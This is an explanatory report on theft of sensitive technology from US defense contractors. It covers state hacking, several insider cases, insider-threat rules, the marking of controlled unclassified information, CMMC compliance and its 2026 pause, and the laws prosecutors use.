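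Much of the material concerned Sea Dragon, a project to put an existing weapon on an existing Navy vessel. The hackers obtained plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that American submarines were supposed to carry by 2020. They also took sensor data, information on submarine radio rooms and their cryptographic systems, and a library used in electronic warfare. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, said that sensor data could help China work out how far away American forces would detect its submarines.

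All of this was on the contractor's unclassified network, although the officials said the material would count as classified once combined. A single file on a sensor or a test may reveal little, but a thief who copies hundreds of them may learn which sounds a submarine can detect. A company that checks the marking on each document can miss this risk.

The accounts of this theft come from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't verify its size or importance. The Navy did not confirm the details. A spokesman, Commander Bill Speaks, said companies must notify the government of incidents that could harm networks holding CUI, but he did not say whether this contractor had.

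That October the Secretary of the Navy ordered an outside review after several significant losses of classified and sensitive information. In *Cybersecurity Readiness Review*, Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues (2019) examined how the Navy managed the problem but did not investigate the individual thefts. They argued that the Navy should extend its protection to whatever "our rivals want." They also concluded that the defense industry "continues to hemorrhage critical data," as Federal News Network reported.

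### Russian intruders in cleared companies

Russia, as well as China, has targeted these networks. In *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian agency for cybersecurity, warned that they had seen Russian state hackers regularly target cleared contractors from at least January 2020 to February 2022. The victims included large and small companies with contracts for work such as missiles, aircraft design, intelligence and combat communications.

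The hackers kept access to several companies over this period, in some cases for at least six months, and repeatedly copied emails and files. In one intrusion in 2021, they took hundreds of documents about a company's products, its dealings with other countries, and its personnel and legal matters. The agencies described the stolen material as unclassified, but some of it was proprietary or subject to export controls. The stolen material gave Russia "significant insight" into when American weapons would be ready and how the military planned to build its communications.

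All of these companies held facility clearances, but intruders still got into their networks. Most of the methods were ordinary, such as deceptive emails, guessed passwords and known software flaws that companies had not fixed. Some intruders apparently needed no malicious software to stay inside because they used employees' real passwords. When victims reset the passwords of accounts they knew were compromised, the intruders sometimes moved to other accounts.

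The agencies did not name the companies, count them or explain how they discovered each intrusion, so readers can't tell from the warning how common such thefts were. They suggested that Russia might also use the stolen emails to find people to recruit as sources. An intruder who reads a company's personnel files may learn which employees are in debt or angry with their managers, and a foreign intelligence service could then try to recruit one of them.

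## Have later insider-threat rules stopped employees from taking data?

Mak, Chung and Gowadia took papers home before the current rules existed. Since 2016, cleared contractors have had to look for insider threats, and the government has begun checking clearance holders continuously. Three employees have still taken valuable data since then, and each got some of it out before anyone stopped him. An earlier theft, by an engineer who left his company in 2014, shows how much a contractor could miss before the new rules.

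### What the government added

In 2016 the Pentagon amended the NISPOM to require insider-threat programs. Companies had until 30 November to write a plan and start carrying it out under a designated senior official, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New Insider Threat Program Requirements for Cleared Contractors* (2016). Another law firm, Steptoe, wrote that the rules required companies to collect and report credible signs of an actual or potential threat, detect insiders who put classified information at risk, and reduce that risk. These duties carried over into the federal regulation, which took effect on 24 February 2021 and gave companies six months to comply, according to Boston College's *Insider Threats Program*.

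The regulation also widened what people must report. The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires contractors and their cleared employees to follow SEAD 3, a government-wide directive. Cleared employees must now report private trips abroad in advance, as well as close or continuing ties to foreign nationals. Contractors overseen by the Pentagon had until August 2022 to apply the travel rule.

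Companies must also monitor what users do on company computers authorized for classified work. The government handles continuous vetting. It used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. Now automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run for as long as a person holds a clearance. The Pentagon had enrolled its whole cleared workforce, including contractors, by October 2021.

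Each of these measures applies to cleared people or classified systems. None requires a company to monitor an ordinary office laptop or would have covered Gowadia after his clearance ended.

Steptoe remarked that the government hoped the programs would give companies some ability to "predict the future." Predicting theft is hard because so few employees steal. Suppose two people at a company of 10,000 are planning a theft, and a screening system flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people and probably both thieves, so roughly one flag in 50 will be right. Security staff who investigate that many innocent colleagues may start to dismiss the alerts. A company can ban a specific act, such as plugging in a personal hard drive, without having to guess who is dishonest.

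### A hard drive that left with its user

Yu Long, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, worked at the United Technologies Research Center in Connecticut from 2008 to May 2014, partly on engines for the F-22 and F-35. In 2013 he began looking for work at state-run institutions in China. That December he emailed one of them several documents to support his application, including the cover page of an export-controlled presentation, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*. He kept a company-issued hard drive when he left, and that summer he opened files on it in China.

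Customs officers raised the alarm when they inspected Long at a New York airport on 19 August 2014, nearly eight months after the emails, and found an application to another Chinese research center that described his engine work. Kidwell adds in *A case of economic espionage* that Long was carrying $10,000 in undeclared cash. On 5 November, officers at Newark airport searched his luggage before a flight to China and found restricted Rolls-Royce documents, although he had never worked for Rolls-Royce. Rolls-Royce had shared them with a group of contractors that was trying to cut the cost of certain metals.

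The research center's computer records showed that Long had printed the Rolls-Royce papers while he worked there. The Justice Department doesn't say whether anyone checked those records before his arrest or noticed that he had not returned the drive. The drive held files from his own projects and from projects he had never worked on.

Long pleaded guilty in late 2016. A judge sentenced him to the two and a half years he had already served, and the government deported him. Fox Business' *Scientist gets time served for theft of military documents* reports that his lawyers told the court he had not given the documents to anyone in China and that the case was "more soap opera than theft." The emails he sent before moving weaken the claim that he gave nothing to anyone in China, though the cover is the only part of the presentation he is known to have sent.

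Later rules would probably have done little to stop Long. As a Chinese citizen he would not ordinarily have been eligible for a clearance, so neither the travel reports nor continuous vetting would have covered him. Export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens, so the company did not need a license to show him engine data. Kidwell credits the case with a change in policy at the Air Force, which now writes requirements for marking and restricting CUI into all its contracts. Markings show employees what they may not share, but an inventory of Long's equipment on his last day would have been a more direct way to keep the drive in Connecticut.

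### A laptop that Raytheon told an engineer not to take

Raytheon had a better chance of stopping Wei Sun, because he told the company his plans. Sun had worked on missile systems in Tucson for ten years and held a Secret clearance, according to Quartz's *Raytheon engineer arrested for taking US missile defense secrets to China*. In December 2018 he filed a notice of foreign travel and wrote that he would bring his company laptop. Security staff ordered him to leave it behind because taking it abroad would break export laws.

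Sun took the laptop anyway. On 7 January 2019, about 20 days after he left, he connected to Raytheon's network from abroad and emailed his resignation. ClearanceJobs (2020) reports that the connection set off the company's insider-threat program, but the resignation, sent in the same session, could have alerted the company by itself. When Sun returned, he told security officials that he had been only to Singapore and the Philippines. His account was inconsistent, and he admitted that he had taken the laptop to China. Raytheon fired him on 15 January, and the FBI arrested him eight days later.

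This case is the closest of the four to an early catch. Raytheon acted within days of the login, and ClearanceJobs concluded that its travel briefing program "clearly was working." But Sun had already taken the laptop to China with at least five export-controlled documents on it. Raytheon could have asked Sun to hand in the laptop before the trip, but neither account of the case mentions anyone doing so.

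It is unclear whether anyone in China saw the files. William Mackie, the lead prosecutor, told Quartz that, in general, someone could copy a laptop left in a hotel room without the owner knowing. ClearanceJobs called it odd that a spy would use a forbidden laptop to resign from abroad and then bring it home. A senior Justice Department official said that Sun had "delivered" the technology to China, but Sun pleaded guilty only to exporting it without a license by carrying it there.

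Quartz wrote that court documents referred to classified files, but the Justice Department's *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military-Related Technology to China* describes the information on the laptop as unclassified. That information included data on an advanced missile guidance system. Judge Rosemary Marquez sentenced Sun to 38 months in prison in November 2020.

### 3,600 files in 16 days

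Chenguang Gong copied files at work in 2023, when all the new rules were in force. He joined a research company in Malibu, California, on 30 January that year to manage the design of circuits for infrared sensors. The Pentagon wanted the sensors to detect missile launches and protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. FBI agent Igor Neyman (2024) described the copying in an affidavit supporting Gong's arrest, *United States of America v. Chenguang Gong*.

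On 16 days between 30 March and 25 April, Gong moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to a flash drive and two external hard drives of his own. He had accepted a job with a competitor by 5 April, and he copied more than 1,800 of the files after that. On 14 April he gave notice, saying he wasn't doing a good job and the company should hire someone better.

The company had a team that monitored its networks, and its monitoring of Gong uncovered the copying. On 26 April staff searched his office and found the flash drive, though he had already deleted or moved many of the files on it. In an interview that day Gong first denied copying anything, then admitted copying three documents, then said he had copied only public ones. The company fired him.

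Four weeks is quick compared with the decades in which Chung took papers home, but it was still too slow. The affidavit does not give the date when the company started monitoring Gong's activity. It mentions the monitoring straight after it mentions his resignation, so the resignation may have prompted it. If so, the monitoring started too late to catch him copying files to the two hard drives, which he last did from work on 10 April. FBI agents did not find either drive when they searched his home on 8 May, and both were still missing when Neyman signed the affidavit in February 2024.

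Gong didn't need much ingenuity. In training on his first day, the company told him not to connect personal devices to his laptop, but he was evidently able to connect three. Despite its need-to-know policy, the company gave him access to the full data repository because he was a manager, and he took files on manufacturing and cooling that had nothing to do with his job. Anyone monitoring the copying should have found some of it strange. He had to convert hundreds of design files before his laptop could hold them, and he couldn't have opened them at home without software that cost more than $100,000 to license. His supervisor said there was no business reason to move them.

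The affidavit does not establish whether the Malibu company was a cleared contractor or whether Gong had a clearance. It does quote the competitor that had hired him describing itself as "a cleared government facility." The Malibu company may well have been cleared too, since much of its sensor work came from Pentagon contracts and its login screen reminded employees to protect CUI. The files carried export and proprietary labels, and Neyman does not mention any classified files, so the duty to monitor classified systems probably did not apply to the laptop.

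The company seems not to have known about the warning signs in Gong's past. From about 2014 to 2022, he applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programs, which are state schemes for recruiting experts from abroad. In 2019, while working for the American subsidiary of a foreign defense company, he went to China twice at the invitation of the programs' organizers. He later wrote to a recruiter that he had taken "a risk" because of his employer. He also kept thousands of documents from earlier jobs. If Gong had held a clearance in 2019, he should have disclosed the trips. But the FBI learned about the applications from his private emails, which routine vetting would not have covered.

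Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets. Judge John Walter sentenced him to 46 months in prison on 17 November 2025, a date inferred from Military.com's *California Man Headed to Prison for Stealing Missile Defense Secrets* (2025). Gong must also pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison for Stealing*. Prosecutors argued that the theft was the latest step in a long effort to help China's military. The charge did not require them to prove that, and neither the affidavit nor the sentencing announcement describes any of the Malibu company's files reaching China.

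The company did warn the competitor, which dismissed Gong around 10 May, nine days after he started there.

### The executive who supervised the investigation

Peter Williams took data from a much better protected network. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's electronic intelligence agency, was an executive at Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes zero-day exploits, tools that break into devices through flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. It sells them only to the US government and its allies, and kept the code on a network with no connection to the internet.

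Isolation like this protects against intruders, but Williams had legitimate access. Starting in April 2022, he used a false name to sell eight components to a Russian broker for promised payments of more than $4 million. He told FBI agents in July 2025 that someone with access could have copied the code to a portable device without triggering an alert. He later admitted that he had taken it that way himself, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

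Zero Day reported that Trenchant learned of the leak only when the FBI told it in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee the person conducting it. The only network breach it found was by a former employee who had improperly gone online from an isolated device. In February 2025 Williams suspended a subordinate, whom the company later fired. Colleagues told the man that the company suspected him of leaking exploits, which he denies doing. In June Williams made another sale, for $500,000, days before a meeting with the FBI about the theft. In August agents confronted him with their evidence and he confessed.

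An insider-threat program's independence depends on who runs it. Neither the court's account, as described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer Even After Learning* (2025), nor the later reports say whether Williams had a formal role in Trenchant's program. But he could follow the search for the thief and steer it away from himself. An inquiry run by L3Harris staff who did not report to him would have denied him that advantage.

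Trenchant paid Williams more than $2.25 million over the three years, but his family and lawyer told the court that he was depressed and had money troubles. Financial checks can find unpaid debts, but they may miss a highly paid executive who feels short of money. It is unclear whether continuous vetting covered him, since he was not a US citizen.

Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were "commercial products", not classified government tools. If that is right, the rules on monitoring classified systems might not have covered them, even though the code was dangerous and kept on an isolated network. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to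 pay the two companies $10 million; prosecutors had sought $35 million.

### Thefts that never reach a court

The contractors' programs did not stop the data from leaving in any of these cases. That doesn't show that the programs never work, because their successes rarely become public. A company that catches an employee with a personal drive on the first day can take the drive, fire the employee and report the matter to the government. Prosecutors may see too little harm to bring charges, and the company has little reason to tell its customers about a near miss.

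Suppose 500 employees at one group of companies try to take data, and the companies' insider-threat programs stop 400 of them. At a second group, 100 employees try and the programs stop none. In both groups, 100 people get data out. If prosecutors charge one in ten of them, each group produces ten court cases, all involving programs that failed to stop the employee. The cases alone wouldn't show that the first group's programs stopped four-fifths of the attempts.

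Court records also leave out thieves who haven't been caught. Long might have escaped notice if customs officers had not opened his bag, and Trenchant might still not know about Williams without the FBI. Court records therefore omit the programs' best results and some of their worst, and it is hard to tell which omission is larger.

The quicker discoveries of Sun and Gong are weak evidence of progress. Both companies noticed within weeks, and computer records made it much easier to work out what the men had taken. But computers also made the theft faster. Gong needed less than a month to gather some of his employer's most valuable designs, so a company that reviews an employee's activity only after a resignation may find the important files already gone.

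Better evidence would have to come from the companies and agencies that run the programs. The eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* requires agencies to oversee contractors to ensure that they have a program that meets national standards, but a company can meet those standards without ever having caught an employee stealing data. A more informative measure would be how many alerts led to a recovered drive or a suspended clearance before data left, and how many led to an employee who had done nothing wrong.

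## Why was unclassified data the easiest to take?

Most of the material known to have left defense contractors was unclassified, including Mak's papers on ship power, the missile data on Wei Sun's laptop and the submarine files that hackers took in 2018. Some of what Gowadia sold was classified, and the public record may exaggerate the pattern because governments have reasons to keep quiet about losing classified material. But unclassified files are also easier to steal, mainly because companies have to copy them widely to build anything.

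### Thousands of drawings on an ordinary network

The Navy might classify a few dozen facts about the patrol aircraft described earlier, such as its detection distance. Engineers also produce thousands of unclassified drawings, test reports, parts lists and repair instructions for the aircraft. If the Navy marked all these documents Secret, everyone who worked on a hinge would need a clearance and a safe. Prosecutors at Mak's trial said that would cost too much.

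Classified information stays on computers that the government has authorized for it. Unclassified drawings usually sit on the company's business network, which also carries email and connects to the internet, so an intruder abroad who gets one employee's password may be able to read them. An employee can take them with even less effort. Chung, for example, printed more than 500 shuttle specifications from his own account.

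Suppliers need the drawings too. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Allison Giddens, who co-owns a parts manufacturer in Georgia, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that it is hard to limit what these companies see. Customers often tell her to give subcontractors only the information they need, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. But she can't black out half of an engineering drawing for the firm that heat-treats the part without removing details that matter for making it.

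### Working out a secret from four ordinary files

Unclassified files can also add up to a classified fact. Suppose the Navy classifies how long the patrol aircraft can stay over a stretch of sea 1,600 kilometers from its base, because a submarine captain could use the figure to slip through between patrols. A thief who has never seen the figure finds four unclassified files:

- a fuel tank drawing, which shows that the aircraft carries 30 tonnes of usable fuel
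- an engine report, which gives a fuel burn of 3 tonnes an hour
- a test schedule, which gives a cruising speed of 800 kilometers an hour
- a training handout, which tells crews to land with 3 tonnes of fuel left

The crew can burn 27 tonnes of fuel, enough for nine hours in the air. Flying out and back takes two hours each way, which leaves five hours over the sea. None of the files contains that figure. Without the engine report, the thief couldn't calculate it, and without the handout he would get six hours instead of five. The result is an estimate, because a real aircraft burns fuel at different rates as it climbs and gets lighter, but other files could refine it.

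An official who reviews documents one at a time will miss what they reveal together. A project with 1,000 files has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 41 billion possible groups of four, far too many to check. A thief who copies the whole folder can work out later which files belong together. American officials saw the same problem in the submarine files stolen in 2018. A large theft from a single project can therefore do more harm than the markings on the files suggest.

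### Rules that relied on the companies' word

The Pentagon's main rule for these networks is DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the government's purchasing regulations. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification*, a company must provide "adequate security" for computers that hold covered defense information, which broadly means the defense-related CUI it handles. It must also report cyber incidents, preserve images (exact copies) of the affected systems, give the government access to information and equipment, and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors. The images could help investigators a lot after a break-in, because without them investigators may need luck to learn what an intruder took, as they did in the Australian case.

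Adequate security generally means following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They include rules on who may use a system, how users prove their identity, how the company monitors its network and what it does after an incident. GAO dates the Pentagon's use of these requirements to 2016, while *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, dates it to 2017. The Pentagon still enforces the second revision, from 2020, although NIST published a third in 2024.

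Companies mostly assessed their own security. They still report a score to a Pentagon database, and contracting officers may consider it when choosing a supplier, so companies have a commercial reason to score themselves generously. An honest company with a mediocre score could lose work to a careless one that reported a high one, and for years the government had little way to tell the two apart.

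### How far companies complied

The available audits suggest that many companies did not fully meet the requirements for protecting CUI. GAO cites a 2019 report in which the Pentagon's Inspector General found that contractors did not implement them consistently. According to CSIS, the Inspector General reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022 and found that all 10 violated the standard.

The fact that all ten contractors were in violation is little evidence of how exposed they were. Suppose a careful company has a 97 percent chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.97^110, or about 3.5 percent. If an auditor counted any missed requirement as a violation, there would be about a 70 percent chance that ten such companies all failed. CSIS doesn't say how many requirements the contractors had missed, or which ones, so a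 violation could be anything from an outdated training record to a login that anybody could get through by guessing the password.

A recent settlement describes more serious failures. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace companies whose contracts supported the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, would pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and prosecutors apply it to contractors that bill for work while ignoring their contracts' security terms.

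Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the government's allegations, which cover January 2018 to October 2024. For much of that time, the companies allegedly had no proper written security plans for their systems, had not fully implemented the required controls, and assessed themselves inaccurately. From February 2023, they allegedly stored engineering and manufacturing files with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the Pentagon's security requirements.

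The government did not identify any particular cyberattack or breach, so the settlement is not evidence of a theft. The settlement also left the allegations unproven. But if they are accurate, a supplier to the Missile Defense Agency went nearly seven years without meeting rules it had agreed to follow, and self-assessment did not reveal this.

### CMMC's three levels

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether companies were following existing rules. Congress had ordered such a framework in the defense act for fiscal year 2020. Companies complained that the first version was too complicated and expensive, so the Pentagon announced a simpler one in 2021. It completed the program's main regulation in 2024 and began adding the requirements to contracts on 10 November 2025.

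A company's level depends on the information its contract requires it to handle. The lowest level is for federal contract information, which is nonpublic information that the government provides or a company generates for the government under a contract.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks under the full program | Who checks during the 2026 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | The company |
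| 2 | CUI | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the CUI is defense-related, otherwise the company | The company |
| 3 | CUI critical to important programs | 110 plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years | Contracts may not require a Level 3 assessment |

The outside assessors are private firms that read a company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of its security measures. The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body, authorizes these firms, and each must first pass a Level 2 assessment by the Pentagon's own center.

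CMMC partly fills the gap left by a facility clearance, because it applies to the unclassified networks that hold most of the drawings. Pentagon officials may waive CMMC assessments, but GAO reports that a January 2025 memo ruled out waivers for work that requires cleared contractors. Like a clearance, CMMC does not cover purely proprietary data such as the company's wing estimate.

### Where the program stood at the end of 2026

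The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Only Phase I, which relies on self-assessment, has taken effect. Phase II would have required outside assessments for many contracts involving CUI from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended Phase II and began reviewing the whole program. It also postponed the later phases, which would have introduced Level 3 assessments in November 2027 and applied CMMC to all covered contracts a year later.

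MeriTalk reports that under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessment, and that Phase II was still on hold at the House hearing of 18 November. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that the underlying duties in DFARS 252.204-7012 remain in force despite the suspension, and that the Pentagon enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessments and selected government assessments.

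The review also took longer than planned. A task force had 60 days to report, which put its deadline in mid-September. On 9 September the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said it was still working through more than 1,100 industry responses totaling over 10,000 pages, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

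It is unclear how many companies hold a CMMC certificate. GAO counted 92 firms authorized to issue certificates and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. A survey by the assessment company Redspin doesn't show the number of certified companies either, because it groups companies that have a certificate with those still working toward one. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents fell into this combined group. Redspin employs CMMC assessors and benefits if companies continue to seek certification.

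There may not have been enough assessors for Phase II. According to PilieroMazza's *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*, a law firm's summary of Small Business Administration (SBA) figures, more than 120,000 small contractors would need some kind of assessment. If a quarter of them, 30,000, needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 92 firms would have to complete about 109 a year, or roughly two a week. Only 290 of the assessors were qualified to lead a team, so each would have to lead about 34 a year. GAO warned that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage.

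### Would outside assessment end false reports?

Supporters of CMMC argue that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own security. The Inspector General's findings and the ILC allegations support this argument, because in each case someone outside the company identified the problem. An assessor who asked for a company's written security plan would quickly find out if it didn't have one.

Outside assessment would still rely heavily on trust. The company pays the assessor, who has some reason to keep a customer happy. The assessor tests only some of the measures and comes back after three years. In between, the company itself affirms each year that it still complies, so its network security could deteriorate soon after the visit without anyone outside noticing.

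The threat of prosecution could make self-assessments more honest, even without a visit from an assessor. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, from a North Carolina business support organization, argues that the pause has made accurate self-assessment more important, because a signed affirmation is a formal statement to the government. But the ILC settlement came in 2026, over allegations dating back to 2018. A company that expects several years to pass before anyone checks its affirmation may risk signing a false one.

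### What compliance costs small suppliers

Critics say that CMMC is too expensive for small companies, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry. The published estimates differ mostly because they measure different things:

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | About $102,000 | A small company's first outside Level 2 assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor, but not the cost of fixing its network |
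| SBA | About $593,800 | Certification of a small firm that needs an outside assessment |
| SBA | About $388,600 | The same for a small firm that may assess itself |
| SmartCert, a five-person company | Just under $200,000 | A quote for preparation, an outside assessment and any fixes |

The SBA's figures weaken the case that outside assessment is the main problem. If the two groups of firms are similar, about two-thirds of the cost remains when a company assesses itself. The Pentagon did not remove that cost by suspending Phase II, because companies still have to meet the same 110 requirements. Those requirements have applied for years, so much of the cost critics attribute to CMMC comes from catching up with older rules.

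Some sellers of security services say the high figures are misleading. In ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC*, the head of Aethon says companies can comply in as little as 30 days, at prices starting from $22,500. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and a starting price is not an average. But SmartCert's quote of $200,000 also suggests that the SBA's figure is too high for the smallest firms, though it still comes to $40,000 for each person at the company.

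The evidence that suppliers are leaving is thinner. Davies said costs and a shortage of assessors were "actively forcing" small businesses to turn down Pentagon contracts. SBA (2026) said the burdens had caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defense work, which groups firms that quit with firms that only thought about it. More than half of the responses to the Pentagon's review supported the pause, but a company can welcome a delay without intending to quit.

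If suppliers do leave, security could improve or worsen. Fewer firms would hold each drawing, so a thief would have fewer places to steal it from. But the military could lose a specialist that is hard to replace, such as Giddens's heat treaters. The firms that leave might also include careful ones that took the requirements seriously enough to add up the cost.

### Would compliance stop state hackers?

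Davies has also questioned how much certification achieves. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, according to SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform*. She described CMMC as a check at one point in time, while the threat changes constantly.

That is true, but many of the intrusions described earlier exploited weaknesses that the standard is meant to remove, such as default or guessed passwords and known software flaws. A company that follows the standard requires a second proof of identity, so a guessed password alone shouldn't be enough to get in. Compliance would probably have stopped some of these break-ins, or at least made them slower and easier to notice.

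A well-funded intelligence service can still try another method or another supplier. The government expected this and designed a separate set of stronger requirements against skilled, persistent attackers. CMMC Level 3 adds 24 requirements from that set. During the pause, contracts cannot require the assessments that would confirm contractors meet them, so the part of the program aimed most directly at state hackers is on hold.

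The best test would compare how often state hackers break into certified and uncertified companies that hold similar files. The pause makes that comparison harder by delaying widespread certification. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported on surveys by two security vendors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which suggest that contractors' confidence exceeds their ability to show what they have done.

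### Fewer files to protect

Both sides agree that the government marks CUI badly. Witnesses at the November hearing said unclear markings lead companies to secure whole packages of files when only a small part needs protection. Main contractors often add to the problem by demanding Level 2 from suppliers that have no access to CUI, in case they need it later. Lyndon Lattie, the head of SmartCert, said the Pentagon's task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

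Clearer marking would help, but narrower marking could make the aggregation problem worse. In the patrol aircraft example, an official who wanted to reduce the burden on suppliers might reasonably remove the CUI marking from the training handout and the test schedule, because neither reveals much on its own. Those files could then go to companies with weak security, where a thief who already had the fuel tank drawing and the engine report could steal them and complete the calculation. To avoid that, officials would have to consider which files are dangerous together before the files went out to hundreds of suppliers.

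Another approach is to make fewer copies. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. A supplier that lost a bid would then have no drawings left on its server for a hacker to find years later. Giddens thought this could help, but said machinists would still need some printed drawings on the shop floor.

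## Which laws fit these thefts, and do prosecutions deter them?

No single US law covers the theft of technology from a defense contractor, so prosecutors choose among several statutes, each written for a different kind of information. The statute they choose determines what they must prove to a jury. They charged Mak mainly under arms export law, Chung under the Economic Espionage Act, and Gowadia under both export law and the Espionage Act. These charges suited the evidence, but employees kept taking data after all three men had received long sentences.

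### What prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, economic espionage and trade secret theft. Economic espionage means knowingly taking, copying or possessing a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. For trade secret theft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the secret must relate to a product in interstate or foreign commerce, and the thief must be aware that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else. Prosecutors can bring the theft charge, the lesser of the two, without proving a link to a foreign state, as they did against Gong.

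The Arms Export Control Act mainly concerns whether someone sent controlled technology to foreigners without permission. In his ruling on Mak's appeal, Smith listed four elements: willfulness, an export or attempted export, an item on the US Munitions List, and the lack of a license. Prosecutors don't have to show that the data was classified, that it was worth money, or that it arrived.

The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense." Courts also require the government to have held the information closely, which in practice has almost always meant that it was classified. The Act punishes people who keep such information without authority or give it to someone not entitled to it, and it punishes those who pass it to a foreign government more harshly.

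Two other statutes depend less on what the thief took. The foreign-agent law applies to anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General, even if they steal nothing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer and obtain information, so it fits network thefts like Su Bin's.

| Law | Information covered | Required intent | Maximum penalty for an individual's first offense |
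|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act: economic espionage | Trade secrets | Intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government | 15 years, $5 million |
| Economic Espionage Act: trade secret theft | Trade secrets related to a product in commerce | Intending to benefit someone else, knowing that it will injure the owner | 10 years |
| Arms Export Control Act | Technical data and defense services, unless public | Willfully violating a known legal duty | 20 years, $1 million |
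| Espionage Act: disclosure or retention | National defense information | Willfully disclosing or keeping it | 10 years |
| Espionage Act: delivery to a foreign government | National defense information | Intending, or having reason to believe, that it will injure the United States or help the foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| Foreign-agent law | None required | Knowingly acting under foreign direction or control | 10 years |
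| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Information on a protected computer | Intentionally gaining access without authorization | 5 years if for profit or to further another crime; 10 for national defense secrets |

Congress raised the fine from $500,000 to $5 million in 2013, according to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021). A court can fine an organization much more. Under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 1831*, as it stood in June 2026, the maximum is $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organization, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organization avoided. For the Delta IV mast, which cost Boeing nearly $50 million to develop, the fine could reach about $150 million.

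The U.S. Code's *Espionage Act* (2020) also gives prosecutors ten years, instead of the usual five, to charge espionage offenses that don't carry the death penalty. When prosecutors indicted Chung in 2008, a ten-year limit would have let them charge him over his 2001 lectures and 2002 printouts, though not over the B-1 manuals he sent in the 1980s. But they had no classified documents to base an ordinary Espionage Act charge on.

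### Mak and the public-domain defense

Export law suited Mak's papers better than the alternatives. None of the papers on his disk was classified, which in practice ruled out the Espionage Act. Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors would have had to prove that secrecy gave the papers economic value, but two officials from Power Paragon's parent company had said that one of the papers was not sensitive. Export law also covers attempts, so prosecutors could charge Mak even though the FBI had stopped the disk at the airport.

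Technical data does not include information in the public domain, and Mak's defense relied heavily on this exception. The regulations listed several ways for information to become public, including sale in bookstores, availability in public libraries, publication in a patent and unrestricted distribution at a conference. The conference had to be generally accessible to the public and held in the United States, so a paper presentation that one of Mak's co-authors gave in Scotland did not qualify.

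Judge Carney told jurors to accept that both papers contained information needed to design or build defense articles, even if a witness had testified otherwise. By law, courts cannot review the State Department's decisions about what counts as a defense article, and Mak had conceded that this decision was final. Prosecutors still had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not public. They also had to prove that Mak acted "with the purpose of violating a known legal duty," but they did not have to prove that he had read the regulations.

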